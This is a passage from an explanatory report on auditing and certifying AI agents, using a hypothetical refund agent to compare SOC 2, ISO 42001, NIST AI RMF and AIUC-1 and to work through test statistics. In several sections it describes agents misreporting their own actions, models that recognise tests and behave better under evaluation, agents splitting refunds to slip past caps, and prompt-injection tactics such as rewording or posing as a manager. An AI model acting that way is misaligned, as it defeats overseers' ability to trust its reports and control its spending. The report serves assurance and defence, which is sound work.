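| Approval, and acceptance of remaining risk | CC8.1 | A.8.32, clause 6.1.3 | A.6.2.5, clause 6.1.3 | Manage 1.1, Manage 1.4 |
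| Release log, with the version to go back to if needed | CC8.1 | A.8.32 | A.6.2.5 | Manage 2.4 |
| Notice to shops | CC2.3 | No direct match | A.8.2 | Govern 4.2 |
| Two weeks of monitoring records | CC7.2 | A.8.16 | A.6.2.6 | Measure 2.4, Manage 4.1 |

An entry in the table means the record is relevant to a requirement, but the record may not satisfy it on its own. An auditor would normally also want to see the firm's written procedure and similar records for other changes.

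The change request and the approval are the easiest to reuse, because every framework covers in some way who decided what and when. The test results are harder to reuse because ISO 27001's control covers security testing, which includes the runs with planted instructions but not the 31 wrong refusals. The impact assessment fits naturally only under ISO 42001 and the NIST framework.

Different auditors may also link the same record to different criteria. Schellman's *How to Incorporate AI Controls into Your SOC 2 Examination* (2024) matches the table on CC8.1 for development and CC9.2 for suppliers, but puts monitoring for unintended use under CC4 and processing integrity. Both choices are defensible. The firm should agree on the links with its auditor before the period begins, since it's difficult to create a missing record afterwards.

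The failed run of 9 March is worth keeping because it shows that the release process blocks a bad change, which no number of successful runs would show.

### SOC 2 reports with AI controls added

A company that already has a yearly SOC 2 examination can ask its auditor to examine AI controls at the same time. The industry calls the result a SOC 2+ report. According to AICPA & CIMA's *Addressing additional subject matter and criteria in SOC 2® engagement* (2019), the auditor also reports on whether the company has presented the additional subject matter in accordance with the additional criteria. The auditor could therefore, in principle, give a clean SOC 2 opinion but qualify the conclusion on the added subject matter.

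ISO 42001 can supply the extra criteria. Schellman describes adding tests of the standard's 38 Annex A controls to Section 4 of the SOC 2 report, where the auditor lists tests and results. The auditor would then give a conclusion on the design of those controls and, in a Type 2 report, on their operation. The added tests would not cover the full management system in clauses 4 to 10 or lead to an ISO certificate. Schellman presents this option as suitable for companies that lack the resources to build that system.

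The added part may be quite small. MGO's *Navigating path to AI compliance*, from another accounting firm, notes that a company that doesn't yet meet all of ISO 42001 can list only the criteria it has met. This is a sensible way to report progress, but two companies could both advertise "SOC 2 + ISO 42001" even if one had 38 controls examined and the other had 12. BDO's *Obtaining Assurance Regarding Your AI Processes*, also from an accounting firm, adds that companies first need to analyze their risks thoroughly and map their controls to the standard.

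A SOC 2+ report on all 38 controls could still be more useful to the shop than an ISO 42001 certificate. The certificate is based on a broader audit, but a Type 2 SOC 2+ report lets the shop see the test results.

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is a second set of criteria. Colby (2026), in *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001*, counts 247 control objectives in the July 2026 version and says it puts more emphasis on technical and cloud security than ISO 42001 does. The matrix divides responsibility among the cloud provider, the model provider, the provider of services that coordinate models, the application provider and the customer. The refund firm is an application provider, so its suppliers or the shops would be responsible for some of the 247 objectives. A reader needs to know which ones the auditor left out for that reason.

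Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* sets out several ways companies can use the matrix. At Level 1, a company fills in a questionnaire about its own controls and can have software check the answers, without an outside auditor. At Level 2, an outside assessor adds the matrix to an ISO 27001 or ISO 42001 certification or a SOC 2 examination. The alliance's page explicitly offers the ISO 27001 route without an ISO 42001 certificate, although Colby says Level 2 requires one.

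Cloud Security Alliance's *Guidelines for CPAs Providing CSA STAR or STAR for AI Attestation Program* (2026) gives accountants guidance on their competence, the scope of the engagement and the criteria. Cloud Security Alliance's *Illustrative Type 2 SOC 2® Report* (2023) is a model report for the alliance's older list of cloud controls. In it, the auditor reports separately on the company's description of its system and on its controls, so a reader can see which criteria each conclusion is based on.

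KPMG's *Reimagining controls assurance with AI* (2026) announces that the firm provides a reasonable-assurance opinion on companies' "AI governance and controls" through SOC 2+. Unlike a consultant's letter, this is an accountant's opinion, but as in an ordinary SOC 2 report, it need not cover how many refunds the agent gets wrong.

The shop should read the auditor's opinion letter, usually Section 1, before relying on any of this. If the letter names the added criteria, the auditor has reached a conclusion about them. Some companies instead attach a table that matches their SOC 2 controls to ISO 42001 or the NIST framework. The table may be accurate, but it is only the company's own claim if the letter excludes it.

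### Three attempts to automate the evidence

Researchers have tried to automate much of this collection. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) extends OSCAL, a NIST format in which companies write their security controls and test results as structured files that software can read. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, already requires OSCAL. The paper adds 16 properties for AI, including the metric to calculate, the threshold it must meet, the reason for that threshold, and whether a failure should stop the work or only raise a warning. The researchers' software calculates the metrics while a model trains or runs, and saves the results with details such as software versions and data fingerprints.

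The first test of the software used a simple credit-scoring model and a public dataset of 1,000 people. The model passed four of five checks. It failed the check on age because the ratio between groups was 0.286, below the minimum of 0.50, and the software automatically opened an item for someone to fix. Without the software, a busy team could easily have missed the failure or left it out of the file.

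The gender check is less reassuring because the paper reports conflicting results. Its results table gives a ratio of 0.818, which passes the 0.80 minimum, but its breakdown by group gives rates of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, a ratio of 0.787, which fails. These may be rates of bad credit rather than approval, since the dataset has 700 people with good credit and 300 with bad credit. In that case, the ratio for good credit would be about 0.90, which passes easily. The output file satisfied NIST's schema, but the schema specifies how the file must be structured, so satisfying it doesn't show which of the three ratios is right.

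The second trial used an existing model that marks 105 anatomical structures in CT scans, with results split by patients' age and sex. The same software ran without changes to the model's code and produced 37 rows of results. This is decent evidence that the format can handle two very different systems. The paper doesn't give the scores in those rows, so the trial doesn't show whether the medical model was accurate. The researchers leave language models to future work, so they haven't tested the format on a system like the refund agent.

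AI Trust OS, from Bandara and colleagues, checks a company's live systems. It reads the settings of services such as Amazon's cloud and the code host GitHub, and links each result to several frameworks. In a single run on 6 April 2026, on a workspace for a firm called Acme Financial Services, it made 15 findings across eight services and scored the firm 61 out of 100.

The software's best result was finding a custom model that was running in production but missing from the firm's inventory. It also flagged a model name that points to whichever version is newest. An auditor who sampled from the firm's own list of changes would probably have missed both. However, finding one undeclared model in one workspace doesn't show how many the software would miss elsewhere.

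Other parts of the design need more work. The software adds a digital fingerprint to each result so that an auditor can detect tampering, but it calculates the fingerprint only from the result's identifier, status and workspace. Someone could change the number of users without two-step login from 3 to 0, and the fingerprint would stay the same. Bandara and colleagues also state that the checks never take in prompts or personal data. Yet one check found 43 email addresses in logs of the firm's AI products, and it is hard to see how it could have done so without reading the logs' contents.

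The software can also use a language model to write a SOC 2 system description from the checks that passed. A description based only on passed checks would be a poor starting point for an audit, since managers have to assert that the description is fair.

*Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) describes software that records what an AI application does as it runs. The example is a loan-approval assistant. The software blocks a request when it detects an attempt to manipulate the assistant, removes personal data such as email addresses, and logs the call to the model. It then stores fingerprints of the input and output and links the log to a human reviewer's decision. A similar log for the refund agent would help a shop reconstruct a disputed refund.

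The example shows that the pieces work together on an illustrative application. Naik and colleagues don't report how many attacks the software caught or missed. They link the records only to the EU AI Act and plan to add SOC 2 and ISO 42001, so they haven't yet shown that one set of Traccia records can serve the frameworks discussed here.

None of these three papers reports that an outside auditor accepted the output as evidence. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues acknowledge that regulators or official assessors would first have to recognise the format. People with a commercial interest wrote much of this research. Cilla Ugarte founded the company that develops the OSCAL software, and most of the Traccia team work for the company that makes Traccia. The obvious next experiment would be to give the files to several auditors and record what they accept, what they reject, and what else they ask for.

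The crosswalks inside the software also need checking. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues match the EU's requirement for human oversight to "Govern 6.3", but NIST's list stops at Govern 6.2. They also match logging to ISO 42001's A.6.2.4, which covers verification and validation. Bandara and colleagues link a check to section A.14 of ISO 27001, which exists in the 2013 edition but not the current one. A human auditor would catch these errors quickly, but software would repeat them in every report until someone corrected the table.

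### Where one record stops serving every framework

Sharing records saves work, though estimates vary. KPMG reports that automated analysis, extraction of evidence and documentation cut testing time by about 18% in recent engagements. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues cite an estimate that compliance technology reduces costs by 40–70%, but that estimate isn't specific to AI records. The stronger claim, that evidence gathered once can serve every framework, has several problems.

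The frameworks can require different things from the same record. A colleague's click on "approve" may be enough to show approval under SOC 2. Under ISO 42001, the auditor would also want to know whether the new version met the firm's release requirements, and Manage 1.1 in the NIST framework covers whether the system achieves its purpose and should go ahead. A click alone could not be reused later to show these things, so the firm can design the approval form for the most demanding reader, with the test result, the limit and the remaining risk on one page.

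A record with the right content can still fall outside a SOC 2 report's period or wait months for an ISO audit. OneTrust has one SOC 2 report for October 2024 to September 2025 and another, on its Certification Automation system, for May 2025 to April 2026. An approval from January 2025 is too early for the second report. ISO auditors who visit the refund firm each February would first see the March upgrade almost a year later.

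Logs may be deleted before an auditor needs them. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a file of machine-readable rules for each AI agent and gives an example for an agent that makes bank payments. The example links its rules to ISO 42001, the NIST framework and the EU AI Act, but it only requires the bank to keep logs for 90 days. Under that rule, the refund firm could delete its logs of the 18 June release before an auditor examining the whole year had selected any changes to review. The firm has to keep logs long enough for the slowest audit, which may conflict with its wish to delete customers' messages quickly.

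Differences in scope can also limit how far the records can be reused. METR's SOC 2 report leaves out developers' sandboxes. If the refund firm also excluded sandboxes and ran its 500 test cases in one, its auditor could still use the results as evidence of testing, but would have to check whether the sandbox had the same prompt, tools and refund cap as the live agent. An ISO 42001 certificate might cover the whole firm while the SOC 2 report covers only its American service. Even an excellent test record from the European version of the agent would then help with the ISO certificate but do little for the SOC 2 report.

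Automated checks don't show whether a record is good enough. Mavračić's software checks that each rule file has the right structure and at least one link to each framework. The rules printed in the paper allow low-risk payments of up to 2,000 to people the customer has paid before and send certain riskier payments to a human, but none covers a low-risk payment of 3,000 to someone the customer has paid before. The full file may cover this case, but a file with such a gap could still pass the checks, so someone who understands payments has to read the rules.

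A genuine test record can also mislead. Suppose the refund agent wrongly refuses 6% of valid requests, and the firm's limit is 5%. In a test on 500 randomly chosen valid requests, the agent has about a 20% chance of refusing 25 or fewer and passing. An engineer who repeats the test with fresh requests until it passes has about a 67% chance of getting a pass within five attempts (1 − 0.8⁵). If the firm saves only the passing run, its reports for every framework will rely on the same misleading record, even though the record is genuine and correctly dated. Saving every run and showing the number of attempts next to the result would let an auditor see the problem.

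## Tests of the AI system itself as audit evidence

In the examples so far, the refund firm chose its own test cases, ran them and kept the results. An auditor could confirm that the tests took place without trying the agent. Some schemes also have outsiders test the system, and count the results as evidence.

### Germany's AIC4 criteria

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI, unrelated to the British standards body) took an early step in this direction with its *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* (2021). AIC4 extends C5, the office's catalogue of security criteria for cloud services, with criteria on robustness, performance, reliability, data, explainability and bias.

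For robustness, a provider has to analyse what could go wrong and put safeguards in place, and the audit report should show customers how robust the service is and in what respects. However, the German BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* page says that how far robustness can be audited is an open question, and warns that a service with an audit report may still not be robust enough for a particular customer.

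AIC4 now has little future. The Federal Office for Information Security has decided not to update it while international work on test methods is moving quickly, and no procedure exists for certifying a provider against it. It was designed for tasks such as classifying images and processing text, not for agents that spend money. The underlying C5 catalogue also has a new edition, which Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5):2026* dates to 7 April 2026. KPMG notes that this edition becomes binding for assessment periods from 1 June 2027.

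### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC-1 is a private standard written specifically for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched it in 2025. In July 2026, AIUC sent the text and its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. That edition has 51 requirements in six areas, and which ones apply depends on what the agent can do.

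| Area | Requirements | Examples for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keeping one shop's customer data away from other shops |
| Security | 10 | Detecting planted instructions, and blocking actions beyond the agent's permissions |
| Safety | 12 | Testing before release, and blocking offensive or off-topic answers |
| Reliability | 4 | Preventing invented answers and unauthorised use of tools |
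| Accountability | 15 | Named approvers for changes, logs, plans for failures, and checks on the model provider |
| Society | 2 | Guardrails against use in cyberattacks or for weapons of mass destruction |

Each requirement in the standard lists controls that a company "should" have and others that it "may" have. For tools, a company should restrict the agent to approved functions, check the details of each call before it runs, cap transactions and log everything. Human approval for sensitive actions is a "may". The refund firm could therefore let its agent pay large refunds without human involvement and still meet this requirement, as long as it had some cap. AIUC's requirements to send high-risk outputs to a human reviewer and to let users stop or redirect the agent are also optional.

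Six of the 51 requirements are for outside testing at least every three months. The tests cover adversarial attacks (including planted instructions), harmful outputs, off-topic outputs, customer-defined risks, invented answers, and tool calls.

AIUC's submission uses an unauthorised refund as its worked example. The company shows the transaction limits, the records of past tool calls and the settings that restrict the agent's tools. A tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, read restricted data and make decisions outside its job. The report records the acceptance criteria, findings, fixes and retest. This is much closer to what the shop wants to know than a record of who approved a prompt.

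AIUC also advises against treating a model's displayed reasoning as proof of what it did, because the model may not have used the steps it displayed. AIUC prefers records of inputs, tool calls, permissions and consequences. For the refund agent, a tester should count forbidden refunds in the payment records rather than rely on what the agent reports.

### No maximum failure rate

None of AIUC-1's six testing requirements sets a limit on how many attacks may succeed. When adversarial testing finds a weakness, the company should assign someone to fix it by a deadline based on its severity. The report in the refund example includes an acceptance criterion, but the institution using the agent decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Unlike ISO 42001, AIUC-1 has outsiders measure the failure rate, but both standards leave others to decide what rate is acceptable.

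The standard requires a company to define which changes need formal approval. Its examples include a different model, a material change to the prompt, and any change that moves evaluation results by 10% in either direction. The 10% threshold could miss serious failures. Suppose a new prompt raises the share of attacks that succeed from 0.2% to 0.4%, which doubles forbidden refunds. The share that the agent resists falls only from 99.8% to 99.6%, well under the threshold. The company also has to run the evaluation first to learn whether the change needs approval.

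### Who tests, audits and certifies

AIUC-1 certification typically takes four to eight weeks, according to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). AIUC's staff look for gaps, work with the company to close them, and then test the agent. An audit firm examines the evidence against the standard. Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services* adds that the auditor's report goes to AIUC, which issues the certificate. The certificate is valid for 12 months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page by Fin, which holds one.

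AIUC accredits the auditors itself. Schellman (2026) announced in February that it was the first to be accredited, and Sensiba has provisional accreditation. The British BSI offers an audit of operational controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* page. These firms review more than policies. Sensiba, for example, says it reviews production code, configuration and logs.

Schellman stresses that it acts only as an assessor and doesn't advise the companies it audits. AIUC helps a company close its gaps and then decides whether to certify it, a combination that the international rules for ISO 42001 certifiers forbid.

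The company seeking the certificate also chooses its auditor and which agent to certify, including the tools and data flows to cover, as Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The refund firm could certify a version of its agent that only answers questions about orders, and a careless buyer might assume the certificate covered refunds too. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered. He also warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the safety and society requirements.

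### The interest in selling insurance

AIUC also sells insurance for AI agents, and certification makes companies eligible for it. The same company therefore writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and earns money from the insurance. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and some of the ratings were inflated.

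AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents. This is a serious argument, since an insurer has to pay for the damage a bad agent causes, while an auditor who passes one might lose some reputation years later.

The argument's strength depends on who pays the claims. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), AIUC earns commission and contingent commission on a partner insurer's policies. Contingent commission often depends on the policies' profitability, so AIUC could lose income if certified agents caused many claims. But that loss is a much weaker penalty than paying the claims, and ordinary commission rewards selling more policies.

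Even an insurer that pays every claim can profit from covering unsafe agents, as long as it knows roughly how unsafe they are and charges enough. A refund agent that loses $50,000 a year could be profitable to insure at a premium of $80,000. Insurance therefore gives AIUC a better reason to measure failure rates accurately than to insist on low ones, and no particular reason to show the shops those rates.

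In its submission, AIUC discloses its commercial interest in outside assurance and warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". If AIUC's tests missed an attack, every certified agent could be vulnerable to it.

### The partnership with the AICPA

On 19 October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint assurance offering, which the Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. Bramwell reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. The offering is in a pilot phase and due to launch fully in early 2027, so it is too early to judge it by its results.

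The combination makes sense in principle because a shop would want evidence about both the refund firm's procedures and the agent's behaviour. At present, it may have to get that evidence from separate documents with different dates and scopes.

The AICPA's involvement could also help answer one of Zeltser's criticisms, that AIUC-1 is a "standard" only on AIUC's own authority. It doesn't by itself change who runs the tests or who sells the insurance. Buyers will most need to know whether the accountant's opinion covers the test results or only the controls, with the results attached as other information.

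### KPMG's 900 tests

KPMG holds the best-known AIUC-1 certificate so far. KPMG (2026) announced on 27 August that it was the first Big Four accounting firm to be certified, for an agent called aIQ Capture. According to CFO Dive, the agent interviews KPMG's professionals by voice and turns their expertise into material the firm can use in client work.

KPMG reported more than 900 technical tests, covering invented answers, conversations in high-risk domains, content safety, planted instructions and other difficult scenarios. Aisha Tahirkheli, the KPMG principal responsible for ethical AI use across its US operations, told CFO Dive that the tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities. She added that the certification "doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity from risks".

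This is more than most companies disclose about their agents, but it leaves out much of what a reader would need to interpret the result:

| KPMG and its spokeswoman disclosed | The announcement and interview left out |
|---|---|
| More than 900 tests | How many tests covered each risk |
| The main kinds of test | The attack texts, and whether testers could adapt after a failed attempt |
| No critical or major vulnerabilities | How many attacks succeeded with less serious results, and what counts as "major" |
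| The name of the agent | The model version, the prompt and the test dates |
| Certification under AIUC-1 | Whether the result describes the agent before or after any fixes |

Some attacks may have succeeded even when testers report "no critical or major vulnerabilities", because they might have found a dozen weaknesses and rated them all minor. Those ratings could be reasonable for an agent that interviews colleagues, but a reader can't calculate a failure rate from the reported result.

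KPMG has good reasons not to publish everything. A list of attacks that nearly worked would help attackers, and companies following AIUC-1 are expected to store test records securely. Publishing the number of attempts and successes for each kind of attack would be much less risky.

The number of tests is a poor way to compare agents. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voices, reports 5,835 tests across 14 risk categories for its own certification. That is over six times as many as KPMG reported, but without details of the attacks and their results, the count doesn't show that the ElevenLabs agent is safer, or even that it was tested more rigorously.

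Tahirkheli also said that not every agent needs independent certification, and that the level of testing should depend on an agent's purpose, authority, access and potential impact. By that standard, the refund agent needs demanding tests, because it takes instructions from strangers and can send them money.

### Agreed-upon procedures

An accountant can also report on an AI system's behaviour through an agreed-upon procedures engagement. The accountant reports the findings from each agreed step but gives no opinion.

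The steps have to be objective enough for another accountant to follow them and get much the same answer. "Assess whether the agent is safe" would not qualify, but counting the refunds in a sample that broke the shop's policy would. Part of a report on the refund agent might look like this:

| Agreed procedure | Finding |
|---|---|
| Draw 300 refund decisions at random from the October log, and compare each one with the shop's written policy. | Four of the 300 broke the policy. |
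| Run each of the 900 attack texts in the agreed file once. | The agent paid no forbidden refunds. |
| Compare the model version, prompt and tools in the 900 runs with those serving customers on the same day. | The model version and tools matched. The runs used prompt 214, and customers were using prompt 215. |

The accountant doesn't comment on whether four errors are too many or whether the different prompt matters. A reader can calculate from the first finding that the agent's error rate in October was probably between 0.4% and 3.4%. The third finding is a good reason to ask for another test.

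Agreed-upon procedures suit AI agents because they don't require the accountant to give assurance. LBMC's view, discussed earlier, is that auditors can't give reasonable assurance on the outputs of generative AI. An accountant doing agreed-upon procedures can report that an agent made four errors without judging how good it is overall.

The client helps choose the procedures, which is a weakness. The client must acknowledge that they suit the purpose of the engagement, but the accountant doesn't vouch for them. If all 900 attack texts are only polite requests for money that the customer isn't owed, the accountant can truthfully report that none succeeded. A large shop could avoid this by hiring the accountant itself and having a security specialist write the attacks. A small shop could at least ask to see a few of the texts.

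### 900 attacks and no forbidden refund

Suppose testers draw 900 attack texts independently from a very large pool, try each once on the refund agent, and get no forbidden refunds. This example is separate from KPMG's tests, which covered several risks. KPMG did not report how many of its attacks succeeded.

The calculation is the same as for the 25 clean approvals in the SOC 2 example, with *p* now standing for the chance that an attack from this pool succeeds:

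(1 − *p*)⁹⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/900) ≈ 0.0033

The 95% upper bound is therefore about 0.33%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean tests gives nearly the same answer.

At a success rate of 0.33%, 3,000 similar attempts would lead to 10 forbidden refunds on average, and about one in seven such batches would lead to 14 or more. A set of 900 tests with no successes can't rule out 10 successes in the next 3,000 attempts, though the true rate could be far lower or even zero.

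Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a successful attempt does. If code outside the model caps each refund at $200, 10 successes cost the shop at most $2,000, which it might regard as a normal business expense. If a success meant that the agent published every customer's address, even one in 3,000 attempts would be too many. Ruling out such rare failures by testing alone takes a lot of tests. The testers would need about 3,000 tests without a success to bring the bound down to 0.1%, and about 300,000 to bring it down to 1 in 100,000.

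The bound also gets weaker if the 900 tests cover several risks. With six kinds of attack and 150 tests of each, the upper bound for any one kind is about 2%.

Reusing attack texts also weakens the evidence, as in the NIST example. If the testers tried only 30 texts, each with 30 different orders, and success depends mainly on the text, up to about 9.5% of the texts in the pool might work.

Retesting a fixed agent with the same attacks causes a similar problem. Suppose 12 of the 900 attacks succeed at first, the firm rewrites the prompt, and the testers run the same 900 again with no successes. The second run shows that the firm fixed the 12 weaknesses it knew about. It doesn't support the 0.33% bound, because the firm adjusted the agent to those attacks. To support that bound, the testers would need to run 900 new attacks.

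### When the bound stops applying

The 0.33% figure applies to one agent facing one pool of attacks, and real attackers don't draw from that pool. A customer whose first attempt fails can reword the message, claim to be the shop's manager, or split the request into several innocent-looking steps. The attacker may also learn something from each refusal about what the agent checks for.

An attacker also needs only one text that works. Suppose that 1 in 5,000 texts in the pool makes the agent pay every time. A random sample of 900 would contain no such text about 84% of the time, and the report would then show no failures. If one customer later finds a working text and posts it on a forum, anyone who copies it gets a refund. The average success rate across the pool is still tiny, but it is now a poor guide to the shop's losses. Testers should therefore spend part of their time searching as a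 real attacker would, pursuing whatever seems to be working. This search doesn't produce a success rate for the pool, but it is more likely than random sampling to find the text that ends up on the forum.

A new model version weakens the evidence from earlier tests. If the firm moves from version 8 to version 9 the day after the tests, the 900 results describe an agent that no customer is using. They are still some evidence about the new agent, since the prompt, the tools and the $200 cap are the same, but someone has to explain why the two models should respond alike. If the firm runs 100 new attacks on version 9 and all of them fail, those results alone support an upper bound of only about 3% on the attack success rate.

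The most awkward possibility is that the model recognises the tests. During evaluations, some models have remarked that a scenario looks like a test. If the orders come from "Test Shop" and every customer is called Jane Doe, an agent might refuse planted instructions that it would follow in real conversations. Running 90,000 such tests instead of 900 wouldn't help, because they would all measure how the agent behaves when it recognises a test.

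The firm can make its tests harder for the agent to recognise by building them from real past conversations with the personal details changed. It can also plant malicious instructions in live traffic and block any resulting payment at the last step, outside the model. If the agent follows 2% of the planted instructions in live traffic but none in the laboratory, the firm shouldn't trust the laboratory result.

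### What retesting can fix

AIUC addresses these problems mainly by testing often. Outside testers return at least every three months, while ISO surveillance auditors visit once a year. According to Schellman, the tests include thousands of adversarial scenarios derived from real incidents, so testers can add new attacks as criminals invent them.

Quarterly tests would be good at catching large increases in the attack success rate. If a new model raised the rate to 0.5%, a fresh set of 900 attacks would have about a 99% chance of including at least one success. At 0.1%, the chance would be about 59%. But the firm might not find out for three months. If customers made 3,000 hostile attempts in that time, the shop would already have issued about 15 forbidden refunds at the 0.5% rate.

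The refund firm would also make about 100 changes between one outside test and the next. AIUC-1 partly covers this gap by requiring the company to run its own tests before releasing any change that needs formal approval. AIUC's submission goes further, recommending that financial institutions reassess the affected risks after any material change to the model, prompt, tools, permissions or limits. AIUC prefers targeted retests to full ones where the institution can show that the rest of the system is unaffected. That seems sensible for a new refund limit enforced in code. With a new model, it is much harder to show that the rest of the system is unaffected, because the model can change the agent's behaviour in every task.

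Zeltser points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and advises buyers to ask for evidence from the most recent quarterly test. The shop should ask how many attacks were tried, how many succeeded, and which model version was tested, so it can compare that version with the one now in use.

Frequent testing helps less against adaptive attackers and models that recognise tests, because repeating the same kind of script every quarter will produce the same kind of result. AIUC-1 calls for structured red-teaming as well as standard attacks, and for monitoring that detects hostile inputs in live use. Monitoring is particularly valuable here because it covers the attacks that customers actually make, although it can miss attacks that nobody has learned to recognise.

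The refund firm could do more than the standard requires at a fairly low cost. Its release software could run several hundred attacks before each of the 400 changes goes live, and an outside tester could keep a separate set that the firm never sees. If the agent does well on the firm's attacks but badly on the tester's, the firm has probably been blocking individual attack texts instead of fixing the underlying weakness.

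## Which safety properties the frameworks' texts cover

None of SOC 2, ISO 27001, ISO 42001 and the NIST framework requires the refund firm to let outsiders attack its agent with texts the firm has never seen. The measures they do call for vary by safety property.

### The coverage table

The table below uses four ratings:

- "Silent" means that no provision names the property or plainly includes it.
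- "Process" means that the company needs a policy, control or review that reaches the property, but could comply without ever counting how its agent behaves.
- "Measurement" means that somebody has to test or evaluate the property in the AI system.
- "Threshold" means that the result also has to stay within a limit.

Points of focus and guidance don't count as coverage, because companies can ignore them. Very broad duties don't count either. For instance, NIST's outcome on monitoring a system's behaviour in production (Measure 2.4) could cover every property or none, depending on which risks the company has listed.

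| Safety property | SOC 2 (current) | SOC 2 (October 2026 draft) | ISO 27001 | ISO 42001 | NIST AI RMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to planted instructions | Process (CC6.6, CC7.1) | Process | Process (A.8.29) | Process (foreseeable misuse) | Measurement (Measure 2.7) |
| Staying within granted authority | Process (CC6.3) | Process | Process (access rights) | Process (A.9) | Process (Manage 2.4) |
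| Honest reporting of its own actions | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Dangerous capabilities | Silent | Silent | Silent | Process (foreseeable misuse) | Silent |
| Reliability of outputs | Process, if the company chooses processing integrity | Process, on the same condition | Silent | Measurement (A.6.2.4) | Threshold that the company sets (Measure 2.6) |
| Stability when the model changes | Process (CC8.1) | Process | Process (A.8.32) | Process (clause 8) | Process (Manage 4.1) |

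Seventeen of the 30 cells are "process" and ten are "silent". The only threshold is one that the company sets for itself.

The draft column is based on the list of new topics that Umesh reports. That list includes prompt manipulation and model monitoring as points of focus, so they don't change a rating, although a new criterion on either topic could change one.

None of the texts specifically calls for checking whether the agent's reports of its own actions are true, so the row on honest reporting is empty. This is the most worrying gap for the shop, because its staff rely on those reports.

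### The cells that a reader could dispute

NIST's Measure 2.6 comes closest of any provision in the texts to setting a pass threshold. It calls for evidence that the system is safe, but the metrics it mentions, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-2.6*, concern reliability, robustness, real-time monitoring and response times after failures. The threshold is therefore in the reliability row.

The row on dangerous capabilities has no threshold because those metrics describe malfunctions, and an agent that skilfully breaks into other computers on request is not malfunctioning. There is a case for including one, since such an agent is still unsafe. NIST's separate profile for generative AI lists weapons information and cyberattacks among its risks, so this cell would be at least "process" for a company that also applied the profile.

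The threshold also doesn't require a company to put numbers on its risk. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how serious its consequences would be, so a company needs some view of both before it can compare its risk with its tolerance. The refund firm could call wrong refunds "unlikely" and "minor", set its tolerance at "low to moderate", and meet the threshold without counting anything.

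ISO 42001 may produce better evidence of reliability in practice, although its reliability rating is lower. The British standards body BSI calls its requirements "process-level", and Naik and colleagues call it process-oriented, so both might rate this cell as "process". The argument for "measurement" is that control A.6.2.4 covers validation, and validating a refund agent means checking whether it pays the refunds it should. A company can exclude the control, but it would have to explain to an auditor why an agent that handles money needs no validation.

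SOC 2's criterion on changes, CC8.1, also requires tests but doesn't specify what they must cover. One of its points of focus is much closer to the stability property, because it has the company evaluate whether the modified system can still meet its objectives. If that point were mandatory, the cell would be "measurement".

SOC 2's criterion CC6.6 requires protection against threats from outside the system's boundaries. The measures listed under it, such as firewalls and intrusion detection, are designed to keep intruders out, but a planted instruction arrives inside a complaint that the agent is supposed to read. CC6.8 covers malicious software, and a planted instruction is text rather than software. CC7.1 is more relevant because it requires a company to look for newly discovered vulnerabilities, and a competent auditor could count prompt injection as one.

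CC6.3 requires a company to consider least privilege, which means giving each account only the access it needs. Least privilege would not stop the agent from splitting a $600 refund into three $200 refunds, because its permissions allow each one.

Baker Tilly interprets SOC 2 as covering more than the table shows. It advises companies to have procedures for model drift if their products support decision-making, and suggests logging the model's behaviour and recording every version. This is good advice, but the SOC 2 criteria mention neither drift nor model behaviour, so another audit firm could reasonably ask for less.

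SOC 2 also has the wording closest to honest reporting. To meet its processing integrity criterion, a company needs procedures to deliver outputs accurately and "in accordance with specifications", and the points of focus include accurate records. The refund firm could meet this criterion with a payment system that logs every refund correctly, even if its agent tells customers about refunds it never made. The criterion covers those false statements only if the firm's own specifications cover what the agent tells customers.

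SOC 2's most exact language about measurement applies to companies that supply data to customers. For these companies, the points of focus in AICPA's text include defining how accurate the data is and its "uncertainty or confidence interval". If the refund firm sent each shop a monthly error rate, an auditor could ask for the interval around it, but would have no reason to ask otherwise.

### Published comparisons and how far to trust them

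*AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) compares five frameworks with ten causes of failure in government bodies. The causes include "shadow AI" (AI tools that staff use without approval) and "speed asymmetry" (an employee can adopt a tool in minutes, while the rules for it take months or years).

The three researchers, from the University of New South Wales, searched the academic literature for recurring causes. They kept those that they could trace to documented evidence and to a distinct mechanism, then looked for matching provisions in each framework. "Full" means explicit controls or lines of accountability, "partial" means general guidance that an organisation would have to adapt a good deal, and "none" means that they found nothing relevant. Adding up their ratings gives these totals:

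| Framework | Full | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| ISO 27001 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| COBIT (a framework for governing IT) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| NIST AI RMF | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| ISO 42001 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

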